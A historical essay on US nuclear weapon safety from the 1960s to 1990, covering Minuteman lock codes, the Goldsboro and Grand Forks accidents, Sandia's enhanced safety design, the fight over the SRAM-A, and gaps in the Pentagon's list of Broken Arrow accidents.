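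The distinction hardly matters for control of the missiles. A modern car key contains a chip with a secret code that the driver does not know, but anyone in the driver's seat can start the car if the key is in the ignition. Blair's phrase "secret unlock code" may have been imprecise, since the zeros may have been a dial setting and not a code in the Air Force's sense, but he was right that the panel did not stop the crew.

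Blair first called the Air Force's answer to Congress misleading at best and disingenuous at worst. His 2015 paper makes the more serious complaint that the document showed a picture of the new panel and described an outside code as the practice in the 1970s as well as later. According to the paper, the Air Force did not mention that SAC had introduced this code in 1977, to repair the weakness Congress had asked about.

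If Blair describes the document correctly, Congress received a misleading answer about something it was entitled to know. The Air Force had the facts in its own archives, but the people who drafted the answer may not have read the 1977 history. Deliberate concealment in 2014 is therefore possible but unproven.

### Who decided on zeros

It is harder to show that SAC chose the zeros to defeat a safeguard that its superiors had imposed. The idea for the lock appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), by a group of mostly civilian scientists and engineers. The committee reviewed Minuteman's safety after Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, questioned the missile's design. On 27 September 1961 it recommended a "launch enable system" that would keep each missile disabled until orders to enable it arrived over SAC's alert network, a set of dedicated telephone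 lines from headquarters.

The committee said its preferred design gave the greatest safety from "inadvertent launch". A separate enabling step gives some of that protection even when the crew can carry it out at will, because a stray signal that imitates a launch command will not work on a disabled missile. The committee was also worried about people. It found that codes were handled inconsistently, asked for two-person security throughout, and wanted a barrier to keep the two launch officers from seeing each other during a launch. But it did not specify in its summary recommendation whether the crews could hold the enable code. The pre-1977 panel could therefore help prevent an inadvertent launch while failing to prevent an unauthorized launch by the crew, so this is a less complete case of nominal compliance than the popular story suggests.

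Blair wrote that he spoke in January 2004 to McNamara, who said he had personally seen to the installation of the locks and thought them essential to preventing an unauthorised launch. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." Blair is the only source for this conversation and for the claim that SAC "quietly decided" on zeros to get round the safeguard. He cites no order or memorandum for that claim.

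The motive he gives is plausible. SAC feared that a lock might interfere with wartime launch orders, as General Lemnitzer had feared for the weapons in Europe. But Lemnitzer made his case openly to Congress. If SAC let McNamara believe that the locks withheld control from the crews, it concealed a weakness from the official most entitled to know about it. The SAC history shows that the weakness existed, but the evidence that McNamara did not know about it is one man's report of a conversation held more than thirty years later.

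Popular versions of the story added several errors. Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* presents the Minuteman locks as part of Kennedy's order to fit PALs to every nuclear device. That order, Memorandum 160, covered weapons for NATO commands, and the Fletcher committee had recommended Minuteman's lock more than eight months earlier. Unlike a PAL, the lock acted on the missile and not the warhead. The warhead could detonate only after its own sensors detected the conditions of flight.

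According to the same account, SAC set the code to zeros on "all 50" missiles almost as soon as McNamara left office. Fifty is the size of one squadron, and Blair's column gives no date for the decision. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) repeated both claims. The 20 years in its headline cannot be right, since only fifteen years passed between the first Minuteman alert and the new panels.

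### Malmstrom in October 1962

Launching Minuteman missiles required votes from two launch centres, which was meant to stop a single crew from acting alone. SAC bypassed this safeguard when it first put Minuteman on alert, during the Cuban missile crisis. The missile wing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had ten finished silos but only one finished launch centre. Hallsell, the wing's historian, writes that General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the missiles anyway. Andrus's men wired the critical part of a second launch control unit into the one centre, so that a double crew could turn four keys together. The first missile went on alert on 27 October, and all ten were ready five days later.

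SAC asked for an urgent technical review of the risk of accidental launch. The silos' steel lids stayed locked and the charges that would blow them open were disconnected, so a missile that fired by accident would explode in its silo. For a real launch, a maintenance crew would have to reconnect the charges and run clear. Andrus later wrote that being 99 per cent sure was not good enough when a mistake could start a world war. He also remarked, with some pride, that nobody had yet invented a weapon system that "professional airmen could not outsmart".

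Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described the episode as an evasion of control from Washington. *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Connor's article in *The Independent*, reports a conference talk in which Sagan said that officers at Malmstrom had "jerry-rigged" the missiles to gain "the independent ability to launch missiles immediately". He also said that when this was investigated, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

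Hallsell's account, which draws on Andrus's memoir and SAC's own study of the crisis, confirms the rewiring. But in this account the head of SAC initiated it, so the officers at Malmstrom were not acting without their own command's knowledge. The account does not show that Kennedy or McNamara knew. Because the lids were locked, the officers underground needed help from men at the silos, which makes "immediately" doubtful. Altering evidence would clearly be concealment, but Hallsell mentions no investigation or tampering, and that charge depends on Sagan's research.

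The early Minuteman could come close to launching by accident. Blair contrasts the Air Force's assurance in 1962 that the missile was perfectly safe with that year's crew manual. According to the manual, a certain alarm meant that protection against inadvertent launch was "seriously degraded". The missile had by then met about half the conditions for launch, and one more error or malfunction could start the countdown. The crew had to begin calibrating the missile at once, which would block a launch for about two hours and forty minutes.

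Blair exaggerates when he calls this "less than three hours until doomsday", because a further fault still had to occur. He adds that SAC could then only park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. He says crews resorted to this several times during the Cold War, but he cites no document. Later crews had a command that could inhibit a launch, and they tested it every day.

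## The engineers' warnings about fires and crashes

Locks and launch codes do little to stop a fire or crash from sending current to the wrong part of a weapon. In 1957 Charles Wilson, the US Secretary of Defense, said the possibility of a nuclear explosion from impact or fire was "virtually non-existent". A year later, officials told President Eisenhower that the chance of one during a crash was "essentially zero".

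The weapons did have one strong protection, which engineers call one-point safety. A nuclear explosion requires the high explosive around the core to go off at several points at the same instant. If a fire or an impact sets it off at a single point, it blows the weapon apart and may scatter plutonium, but it should not cause a nuclear explosion. One-point safety does not help if the accident starts the weapon's own firing system, which is designed to set off all the points together. The only barriers then are the switches between the battery and the detonators.

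### The switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out of it. Each had a yield of four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Sandia's engineers worked out what had happened inside the bombs. The National Security Archive has published a much fuller version of their findings than the government had released.

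As the aircraft broke apart, its motion pulled the lanyards that connected the first bomb to the cockpit. The bomb's parachute opened, its battery came on, and it completed every step of the normal arming sequence except one, because the arm/safe switch was still at "safe". It landed nearly intact. The second bomb completed less of the sequence because its parachute did not open. It hit a field at high speed, and searchers never recovered part of it.

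Sandia later concluded that only the setting of that switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". But Stan Spray, who later led Sandia's accident tests, remembered that many people in the weapon programme seemed satisfied at the time that the safety devices had done their job.

The switch in the first bomb worked, so the dispute is about how likely it was to fail. Charlie Burks, another Sandia engineer, said that switches of this kind had operated by accident in some thirty other incidents. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often such switches worked correctly, but the count shows that the last barrier could fail. On the released evidence, the one-switch claim is therefore correct for the first bomb. It does not fit the second, because the parachute failure had already interrupted the sequence. Government censors cut much of Stevens's section on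 the accident, so a fuller technical answer may still be secret.

### A limit without a unit

The official confidence appeared in weapon requirements as a one-in-a-million limit on accidental detonations. Stevens points out that a typical requirement of the 1960s did not specify whether this meant one detonation per million weapons, years or accidents. Sandia's designers took it to mean one per million accidents, each involving one weapon.

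Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee from 1966, worried about how other people might read it. If each weapon had one chance in a million of going off, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons had a much larger one:

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

If the limit applied to each weapon every year, the country would run that one-in-a-hundred risk annually, or about one in four over thirty years. On the designers' reading, thirty accidents with one weapon each would carry a total risk of only about one in 33,000. (Both thirties are for illustration.) An official could quote "one in a million" in good faith without knowing which of these risks he was describing.

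The calculation also treats each weapon separately. According to the National Security Archive, Los Alamos scientists studied in 1960 whether the accidental detonation of one weapon might set off others stored or carried beside it. They called this the Popcorn problem. When they returned to it in 1975, they warned that "there may be a problem".

Walske worked out new limits with Sandia's engineers and issued them on 14 March 1968. They had begun discussing the limits in 1967, months before a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland. The crash ended SAC's practice of keeping armed bombers in the air.

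| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary storage and operation, before launch | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per warhead lifetime |
| Abnormal environment, before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 per warhead exposure or accident |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

An abnormal environment is one, such as a fire, crash or lightning strike, in which nobody expects the weapon to remain fully reliable. The weapon may be ruined, but it must not detonate. For ordinary conditions, the new limit lowered the risk of a detonation among 10,000 weapons to one in 100,000 over their lifetimes.

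Walske's limits were requirements for future weapons, so no one had to change a weapon already in service. They also covered only nuclear explosions, not the scattering of plutonium. In his covering letter, he told the AEC that he understood the new standards would add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon.

The accident record was too small to show whether a weapon met the limit of one in a million. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) counts twenty-three weapons that had burned in accidents without detonating. If the chance of a detonation in each fire were 12 per cent, the chance of twenty-three fires without one would be 0.88 to the power of 23, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the record therefore rules out only risks above roughly 12 per cent per fire. Confirming a limit of one in a million in the same way would take about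 three million fires without a detonation. The real risk may have been far lower than 12 per cent, but any reason for thinking so had to come from knowledge of how the hardware behaved.

### What a fire does to a circuit

In 1968 Jack Howard, Sandia's vice president for weapon development, gave Stevens a small department to study the problem. Stevens saw this as a bet. His staff would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or go back to ordinary development work.

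He distrusted the existing calculations. Military contractors drew elaborate diagrams of everything that might go wrong, gave each event a probability, and calculated risks with a dozen or so zeros after the decimal point. No body of accident data could support such numbers. To see how hard the problem was, his staff imagined an electric stove with switches roughly like those of an early nuclear weapon, and tried to use a computer to list every way it could fail dangerously. They chose a stove to keep the work unclassified. There were far too many combinations for the task to be practical, even on Sandia's fastest scientific computer.

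Spray's group meanwhile burned and crushed real components. A circuit board has metal paths on an insulating plastic. When the plastic chars, it can start to conduct electricity, so current can cross between paths that the designer had kept apart. Some fuses contained solder that was supposed to melt and break the circuit in a fire, but the molten solder could flow back and reconnect the wires. By early 1972, the researchers had found that every plastic coating they tested would allow short circuits within a certain range of temperatures and heating times, so engineers could not rely on the wiring diagram to predict where current could go after a fire.

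One of the faulty designs was Sandia's own warhead for a guided bomb called Walleye. The laboratory had just finished developing it, and factories had delivered about five. Sandia asked the AEC to stop production and recall those warheads, and Sandia's engineers added fuses. The laboratory could act quickly because the warheads had not yet reached the units that would use them.

The remedy that Stevens's department developed from 1969 avoided the need to predict everything a fire might do. Engineers would instead build a few parts whose behaviour they could predict and test. The scheme, which became known as enhanced nuclear detonation safety, rests on three ideas:

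- **Isolation.** A barrier surrounds the parts needed to fire the detonators and keeps stray electricity out. Current can enter only through "strong links", switches built to stay closed to it in a severe accident.
- **Incompatibility.** Older safety switches moved when they received a simple 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft can easily supply. A strong link responds only to a distinctive pattern of pulses that damaged wiring is very unlikely to produce.
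- **Inoperability.** The weapon also contains a "weak link", a part it cannot detonate without. This part fails early in a fire, before the barrier and the strong links do.

As a fire grows hotter, the weak link should fail first and make the weapon inoperable, so that if the strong links fail later, the current they let through cannot detonate it. The scheme depends on the order in which a few parts fail, which engineers can check in a furnace without estimating the odds of every possible short circuit.

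These parts protect against a nuclear explosion, but a fire may still set off the high explosive and scatter plutonium. Sandia first considered a stronger, insulated bomb case. This case would have made the bomb several inches wider and proportionately heavier, and Stevens doubted the Air Force would want it. In 1972 a joint study with Los Alamos recommended insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by heat or impact.

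The new findings soon affected Safeguard, an Army system of nuclear-armed missiles meant to shoot down incoming warheads. In 1972 the Army's own safety reviewers, advised by Sandia, rejected its design. The Army appealed to Walske and showed him a risk figure above his limit. He objected, then asked whether anyone could support even that figure. Stevens answered that nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident. He knew, but did not mention, that the Army had used a computer program written for normal conditions. A joint investigation then found that a single electrical fault could burn through a safety switch and start the launch functions of one of the missiles. Engineers corrected that fault but could not fix other hazards in time, so crews had to leave the warhead disconnected until they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

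### The Fowler Letter

Bob Peurifoy, who had once refused to rely on guards to protect a missile warhead, became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the known accident reports, many of which had been closed to him before, and later said they "scared the hell out of" him. By the end of the year he had concluded that bombs and missiles carried by aircraft needed urgent attention. He wanted to retrofit four older types of bomb with new safety parts, and his superior, vice president Glenn Fowler, agreed.

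Peurifoy once held back a colleague's safety paper, though popular accounts tend to present him as someone who always pushed for safety. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's branch in Livermore, wrote a paper calling for reforms. Don Cotter, a manager, recalled it and told him to support his views with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote it, and according to Stevens, Peurifoy, who was then Brumleve's manager, declined to approve publication because the evidence was too thin for the conclusions. Howard had the paper circulated to selected reviewers anyway. Peurifoy supported safety reform and had himself proposed, in 1966, switches that needed a unique signal. But even a manager with those views could hold back a safety warning for reasons that looked like ordinary technical standards.

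Sandia's top managers heard the retrofit proposal on 1 February 1974. Their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Tom Cook, who ran the Livermore branch, and Al Narath, who ran research, argued that asking for a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes. They also said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would do more good in research. Howard, who had created the safety department, apparently said nothing.

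In April, Fowler and Peurifoy went over their colleagues' heads and briefed General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's weapons division, but got no response. On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in writing. He recommended a ten-year programme to retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four more with new designs already scheduled. Until then, he wanted officials to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk of keeping these weapons on quick-reaction alert, with aircraft loaded and ready to take off. He also wanted the AEC to recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

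Peurifoy said that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because "plausible deniability had been destroyed". The officials who received it could still disagree with Sandia, but they could no longer say they hadn't been told. One of them, Cotter, had left Sandia and now held Walske's old job at the Pentagon. Schlosser quotes him as replying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

### Briefings, studies and a plan

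Cotter and Graves came to Sandia, where Spray showed them weapon parts damaged by fires and crashes, some in his tests and some in real accidents. Stevens writes that both men reportedly became so angry that "their comments defied reason". The presentation became known as the burned-board briefing, and Spray and his colleagues gave it for the next fifteen years. By mid-1985 they had given it about 245 times to some 2,200 people, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen it.

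The warning reached fewer people outside Sandia than those totals suggest. Of the 2,200 people who had heard it by 1985, about 800 came from outside Sandia, although they included secretaries of the armed services and generals. The briefings may have influenced the engineers who designed new weapons more than the officers who kept the old ones.

Stevens writes that officials mostly responded to Fowler by delaying, demanding detailed studies, but his account also contains evidence against that judgment. The main study, which the Pentagon approved in May 1975, covered the whole stockpile, and he calls its technical work remarkably good. Spray and a colleague persuaded the three services to use one definition of modern safety and one scale for ranking accidents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate review at the same time and did not give Sandia the results, even though a Sandia engineer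 had worked on it full time.

Dick Brodie was a retired Air Force colonel who had been executive secretary of Cotter's committee before he joined Sandia. In 1977 he used the joint study to list the most worrying weapons and plan how to retire, retrofit or replace them on a schedule the existing factories could meet. The Department of Energy, which took over the weapons programme in 1977, sent a version of the plan to the Pentagon in September 1978.

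The Pentagon replied in March 1979 that it supported the goal in principle but preferred replacing weapons to retrofitting them. It would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more studies of ten other weapon systems and excluded seventeen. The government eventually carried out three retrofits.

Peurifoy had much more power over new weapons. No new bomb or warhead could enter the stockpile without Sandia's formal release, and according to Schlosser, Peurifoy refused to sign one for any design that lacked the new safety devices. When SAC ordered new cockpit control boxes so its bombers could use coded locks, he also quietly had Sandia include the equipment that sends the unique safety signal. From the late 1970s, new bombs entered service with the enhanced system, and some also had insensitive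 explosive.

Even a modern bomb could lose part of this protection once it was on an aircraft. Late in 1977 the Air Force wanted to carry a new version of the B61 bomb on the F-4, an older fighter-bomber that could not send the required signal after take-off, so it had made Sandia add an external switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two main safety components. Under the proposed rules, crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there while the aircraft was on alert.

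Sandia objected that in the previous four years several F-4s had sent stray voltages to their bombs, and that one of these faults had operated a safety component. Officials at the Department of Energy's military applications office took offence and told Sandia to stop writing to them directly about such matters. Howard protested, and the department sent a review team to an air base in West Germany. The team recommended approving the rules, but Leon Smith, Sandia's member, recorded his view that crews could wait until just before take-off to use the bypass. The bomb had the safeguard, but under the rules it was turned off for the whole period in which it was needed, so compliance was nominal. The Air Force had written the bypass into the bomb's requirements, so this was not concealment. Stevens says Sandia let the matter drop partly because the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear role.

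### The Grand Forks fire and the case for waiting

On 15 September 1980, a B-52 carrying twelve nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had been different, the result could have been worse than the Chernobyl reactor accident. Three days after the fire, a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The explosion killed one airman and threw out the missile's nine-megaton warhead, which did not detonate.

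That June, Peurifoy, Burks and Spray had briefed General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general. After the fire, Leaf looked into the matter again. According to Stevens, Leaf's interest led to better firefighting at SAC's bases and to changes in how crews on alert started their engines. These steps made a fire less likely to reach a weapon, but did not change what would happen inside the weapon if one did.

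Leaf also asked Harold Smith, a consultant from the Air Force's scientific advisory board, to check Sandia's main finding. Smith disagreed with it because he thought a burned weapon would behave quite predictably. He expected so many of its circuits to short to ground that no power could reach the parts that mattered. The fire would make the weapon a dud, which he considered a problem of reliability, not safety. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve". Smith may well have been right about most fires, but Spray's tests had shown that charred plastic could also carry current to the wrong place, and with a limit of one in a million, even rare failures mattered.

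The W-47, the warhead on the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, gave the military a better reason to distrust safety devices. In the mid-1960s the Livermore laboratory gave it an improved safety mechanism, which was so faulty that there was almost no confidence the warheads would work. Livermore spent four years trying to repair the mechanism, and in the end the government had to replace all the warheads. This was a severe case of the always/never conflict, because a device meant to prevent an accident may have disarmed much of the submarine force without anyone noticing. The failure was a strong argument for testing new parts thoroughly before adding them to weapons that worked.

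Retrofits were also expensive. Peurifoy estimated that they would cost about $100,000 per weapon, and White House budget officials estimated $360 million for the Air Force's two most widely used bombs. The Defense Nuclear Agency warned that the money would probably come out of the budget for future weapons. The Air Force was then planning to spend at least $10 billion to put cruise missiles on its B-52s, so it could have paid for the retrofits if it had ranked the danger higher. Work on the B28, the bomb at the top of Brodie's list, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the funds ran out.

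There was also some reason to expect the problem to go away as older weapons were replaced. By the late 1980s, safer weapons had replaced nine of the eleven types that Fowler had named. Serious accidents had also become rare after SAC stopped flying armed bombers on alert in 1968. But Cook and Narath had already argued in 1974 that replacements were coming, and two of the most important weapons were still in service fourteen years later.

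None of these arguments applied to Fowler's request to limit alerts in the meantime. Taking a weapon off a parked aircraft requires no new parts and adds no safety device that could fail and make the weapon a dud. It does reduce readiness, because crews need time to load the weapon again. Whether that was acceptable depended on how likely a surprise attack was, and a Secretary of Defense could have made that judgment if somebody had asked him.

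### How the SRAM-A came off alert

By 1988 the dispute centred on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that SAC's bombers carried. Its warhead, the W69, was about two-thirds of the way through development when Walske issued his limits, so it had none of the new devices. SAC was still loading about a thousand of these missiles onto aircraft on alert.

In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, sent senior officials an invitation to a briefing at Sandia through Troy Wade, who ran the Department of Energy's weapons work. Stevens writes that no reply came. The next month Irwin Welber, Sandia's president, raised the matter with Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary. Salgado agreed that it was serious and that the Secretaries of Energy and Defense should both have heard about it, and he referred Welber to Wade. Wade and Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear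 weapons, then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive.

A review of the department's safety management gave Peurifoy another chance to press his concerns. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had worked on nuclear policy in the White House, chaired the panel, which used the SRAM-A as its main example of bad management. In July 1988 it found that "attention to safety has waned" and that the risk would remain unacceptably high until officials settled the issues. The panel was not fully independent of the people who had raised the alarm, because Peurifoy was its technical adviser and Stevens drafted topics for its discussions. Moe briefed officials at both departments, but nothing changed.

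Some of the resistance still came from inside Sandia. Just before he retired in the spring of 1989, Welber signed a letter about the missile, but he softened the draft and sent it to Wade instead of the under secretary, to keep good relations with the office Sandia reported to. He got no answer. Peurifoy had meanwhile asked Sandia's lawyers whether the laboratory had done enough to make its concerns known, and they found it had.

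On 26 April 1989 Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague in New Mexico. Peurifoy showed him a photograph of the Grand Forks fire, a list of the officials he and his colleagues had briefed, and Moe's findings. Glenn asked what James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, thought of the matter, and Peurifoy said that Watkins did not know about it. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise the subject.

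Watkins sent for Moe, who wanted Peurifoy at the briefing. Peurifoy's immediate superior refused to approve the trip. Narath, who had opposed the retrofit in 1974 and had just become Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day but gave way after some discussion. As Moe remembered it, Watkins was alarmed, said that an accident would embarrass the President, and promised to speak to Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney.

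The two departments then commissioned another study. Barker required it to estimate specific probabilities, although Sandia had argued for twenty years that nobody could calculate them for burned hardware. Meanwhile, Energy Department officials tried to describe the SRAM-A's problems in an annual report to President Bush. According to the *Washington Post*, Pentagon officials objected and held up the report for more than three months. The delay is the clearest sign in the affair that officials tried to keep a known weakness from someone entitled to know of it. The attempt did not fully succeed because, according to Watkins, Bush's national security adviser had explained the problem to the President with Cheney's agreement.

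In the spring of 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to Congress that they were concerned about the missile, Batzel most strongly. Late in May R. Jeffrey Smith of the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. Cheney ordered it off the bombers in June while the study continued. The study confirmed in July that the weapon was not safe enough, and in December Cheney made the order permanent for peacetime.

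Many people credited the laboratory directors with forcing the decision, a view Stevens calls "nonsensical". He says the questions caught the directors unprepared and that Narath later complained of being "blindsided". Stevens was Peurifoy's ally and admits that others may read the events differently, but the record of 1988 and 1989 shows Sandia's presidents moving more cautiously than Peurifoy.

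Stevens also records evidence that Congress knew something about the problem before 1988. Morgan Sparks, an earlier president of Sandia, described the enhanced safety system to the House Armed Services Committee in 1978. In April 1980 he told the same committee that the budget left out the money for improving the stockpile. But a safety programme's lack of funds is much easier to overlook than a picture of a burning bomber.

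In June 1990 the House committee had asked the physicists Sidney Drell of Stanford, Charles Townes and John Foster to examine the matter. Drell was the chairman, and Foster had advised the JCAE on locks thirty years earlier. Their report came out in December, after Cheney's final order. They recommended the enhanced safety system and insensitive explosive for the whole stockpile, and were troubled that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade remained unattended". A congressional review the next year gave twelve of thirty weapon types a D for safety, its lowest grade.

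Peurifoy retired in 1991. He wrote in 2012 that every American nuclear weapon then met the 1968 limits on accidental nuclear explosions. The Pentagon still had no numerical limit for an accident that scatters plutonium.

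## Accident records and what they left out

For much of their careers, Sandia's engineers lacked a full record of past fires and crashes involving nuclear weapons, even as they argued about what such accidents could do to a weapon. The public knew far less. In 1981 the Pentagon published a list of 32 Broken Arrows between 1950 and 1980, and it has added none since. *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) reports that a writer affiliated with the government's nuclear emergency team still insisted in 2023 that there had been exactly 32. In the interview, Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, called the number "completely arbitrary".

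### How an event became an accident

*U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, a copy of reporting instructions with an example dated 1993, describes how a mishap was reported once a unit had graded it a Broken Arrow. The lowest level of command sent an urgent message to the Pentagon's command centre, the responsible commander-in-chief, the headquarters of its own service and the commands in between. If it could not reach them all at the same time, it told the most senior first. The weapons laboratories were not on the standard list of recipients, so their engineers depended on someone higher up to pass on the news.

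*U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the Pentagon's list of accidents with comments by the Center for Defense Information, a private research group. It also gives the Pentagon's definition of an accident as an unexpected event that led to an unauthorised launch that could start a war, a nuclear detonation, the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon, radioactive contamination, the theft or loss of a weapon, or a public hazard, "actual or implied". Less serious events, known as Bent Spears and Dull Swords, were classed as incidents.

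Most of these conditions concern the outcome, not how close a weapon came to exploding. Dropping a bomb without its nuclear capsule into the sea counted as an accident, while a bomb that armed itself on the ground and then did nothing might have counted only as an incident. Schlosser told Drollette that a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile would not count as an accident either. By his count, 16 of the 32 listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear detonation, because the bomb was incomplete or contained no nuclear material. He gives the Pentagon credit for including them anyway.

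### From 17 accidents to 32

*How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) traces the official accident total from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and then to 32. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013) reports that the missile explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, prompted the last revision.

Researchers from the Defense and Energy Departments compiled the new accident list in December 1980 and January 1981 by going through old records and applying the definition then in force. They left out two events that had been on the 1968 list, and both omissions are defensible under that definition. In one, a small retrorocket on a Titan missile in Washington State had fired without damaging the missile or its warhead. In the other, a warhead had come off a Terrier missile aboard the USS *Luce*, fallen about eight feet and been dented.

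The list also leaves out four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them at the time. Maggelet and Oskins could find no reason for the omission. The launches were nuclear tests, which may explain it, because the Pentagon's introduction limits the list to operational weapons. The compilers said the list was complete to the best of their knowledge, but that it was "possible but not likely" that they had missed an early accident, because reporting rules had once varied between the services.

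### Why the totals do not compare

According to Nextgov's *Q&A* with Schlosser, a 1970 report commissioned by Sandia gave a much larger number. For the period from 1950 to March 1968, it counted 1,200 or more weapons that had been in an accident or a "significant" incident.

Sandia's total of 1,200 and the Pentagon's list of 32 can't show what share of accidents the Pentagon hid, because Sandia's report counted weapons and the Pentagon counted events. In 1956, a B-47 bomber slid off a runway in England and hit a bunker with three bombs inside. This is one accident on the Pentagon's list, but it would add three weapons to a count like Sandia's. Sandia's total also includes significant incidents, which the Pentagon's list excludes by design.

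Schlosser used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a third record, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967). It was a secret circular from the Defense Atomic Support Agency, the Pentagon agency that supported the armed services' nuclear work. Schlosser says it covers about 1,000 events.

| Record | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list, 1981 | 1950–1980 | Events that met the definition of an accident | 32 |
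| Defense Atomic Support Agency, 1967 | July 1957–March 1967 | Accidents and incidents, some with training weapons | About 1,000 |
| Sandia report, 1970 | 1950–March 1968 | Weapons in accidents and significant incidents | At least 1,200 |

Even the circular's counting is inconsistent. Its seventh accident is three separate crashes, and the entry for its first incident, in which a trailer carrying a live bomb broke away from a truck, mentions five similar cases. Other entries are close to trivial, such as a training bomb that a crane dropped about three feet onto concrete. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the public list concealed. Looking at what happened in particular cases and how each record described them is more useful.

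### Events the list omitted or softened

Schlosser's strongest example is a fire at the American air base at Lakenheath, England, in January 1961, a few days before President Kennedy took office. An F-100D fighter stood on alert with a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under it. When the pilot started the engines, the aircraft dropped its fuel tanks by mistake. The fuel caught fire and flames surrounded the bomb, but firefighters put them out before the high explosive could go off. According to Schlosser, the American and British governments both denied that the accident had happened.

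An entry in the 1967 circular appears to describe this fire. The front of the bomb's casing melted and fell off, and the heat damaged some of the detonators, but inspectors saw no fire damage to the explosives. The 1981 definition of an accident has a clause about an implied public hazard, which makes it hard to exclude the fire, although a strict reader could argue that the bomb itself had not burned. The circular lists the fire as an accident, but it also uses that word for some mishaps with training bombs. Schlosser says that events overseas were easier to "sweep under the rug", but a foreign location cannot be the whole explanation, because the list contains several accidents at unnamed overseas bases, including the 1956 B-47 crash, also at Lakenheath.

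He names other events that the list omits. In the spring of 1960 a crew unloaded an atomic bomb from a Navy aircraft while the bomb's firing unit was fully charged. The only step left before detonation was the release of that charge into the detonators. At other sites, corrosion set off explosive bolts that blew the warhead off a Jupiter missile, and a short circuit made smoke pour from the warhead of a Nike missile. Some of these events may not have met the Pentagon's definition, and much of his complaint about the definition is that it can exclude events like these.

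The list also understated at least one accident it included. In January 1958 a B-47 carrying a bomb broke a wheel casting at an overseas base, probably in Morocco, and burned for seven hours. The public summary mentions "some contamination" nearby and slight traces on a fire truck and one fireman's clothing, all of which washed off. An entry in the secret circular that seems to be about the same fire describes the remains of the aircraft and bomb as heavily contaminated, with the capsule of nuclear material apparently melted into them. Disposal specialists picked up radioactive particles on their shoes and carried them by car to their home base.

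According to the circular, their exposure was well below the health limits and contamination was negligible for a mile downwind, so the softer version did not hide a public health disaster. But it described the bomb's condition only as "strike configuration", and few readers would have understood this to mean that the capsule was in the bomb when it burned.

### What Sandia's engineers did not see

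The Defense Atomic Support Agency wrote its circular for commanders and others with nuclear weapons responsibilities, and planned to update it quarterly. Peurifoy and Stevens first saw it decades later, when Schlosser showed it to them. Schlosser told Drollette that they had never heard of many of the events and were greatly upset to read about them. According to Nextgov, the Pentagon had considered hundreds of the incidents too minor to report to Sandia's safety officials. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, adds that after a while the Air Force no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident. *Accidents and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2014) describes how misinformation then spread even among people with security clearances.

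Sandia must have had access to a great many reports to count 1,200 weapons in 1970. But a report could reach someone at the laboratory without reaching the engineer who was designing a switch. Peurifoy had worked there for about twenty years before he read the known accident reports in 1973.

The minor events were often the most useful to a designer. The first entry in the circular concerns an inert training bomb that a crew was lowering from an aircraft. Nobody had disconnected its arming wires, so they pulled out as the bomb came down. The bomb then ran through its normal firing sequence and sent current to its detonators. Three other reports had described much the same thing. To a commander, this was a harmless event that called for better crew instruction, but it showed designers that ordinary unloading could imitate a real drop. Harold Agnew, who advised the JCAE on locks, told Schlosser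 that he had watched handlers at a NATO base in 1960 pull the wires from an atomic bomb in the same way.

Another entry describes a live hydrogen bomb that fell through the closed doors of a bomber on the ground. Investigators found faulty insulation in the wiring and a faulty safety switch. These faults were evidence from service that current could reach the wrong place, as Sandia's later tests also showed.

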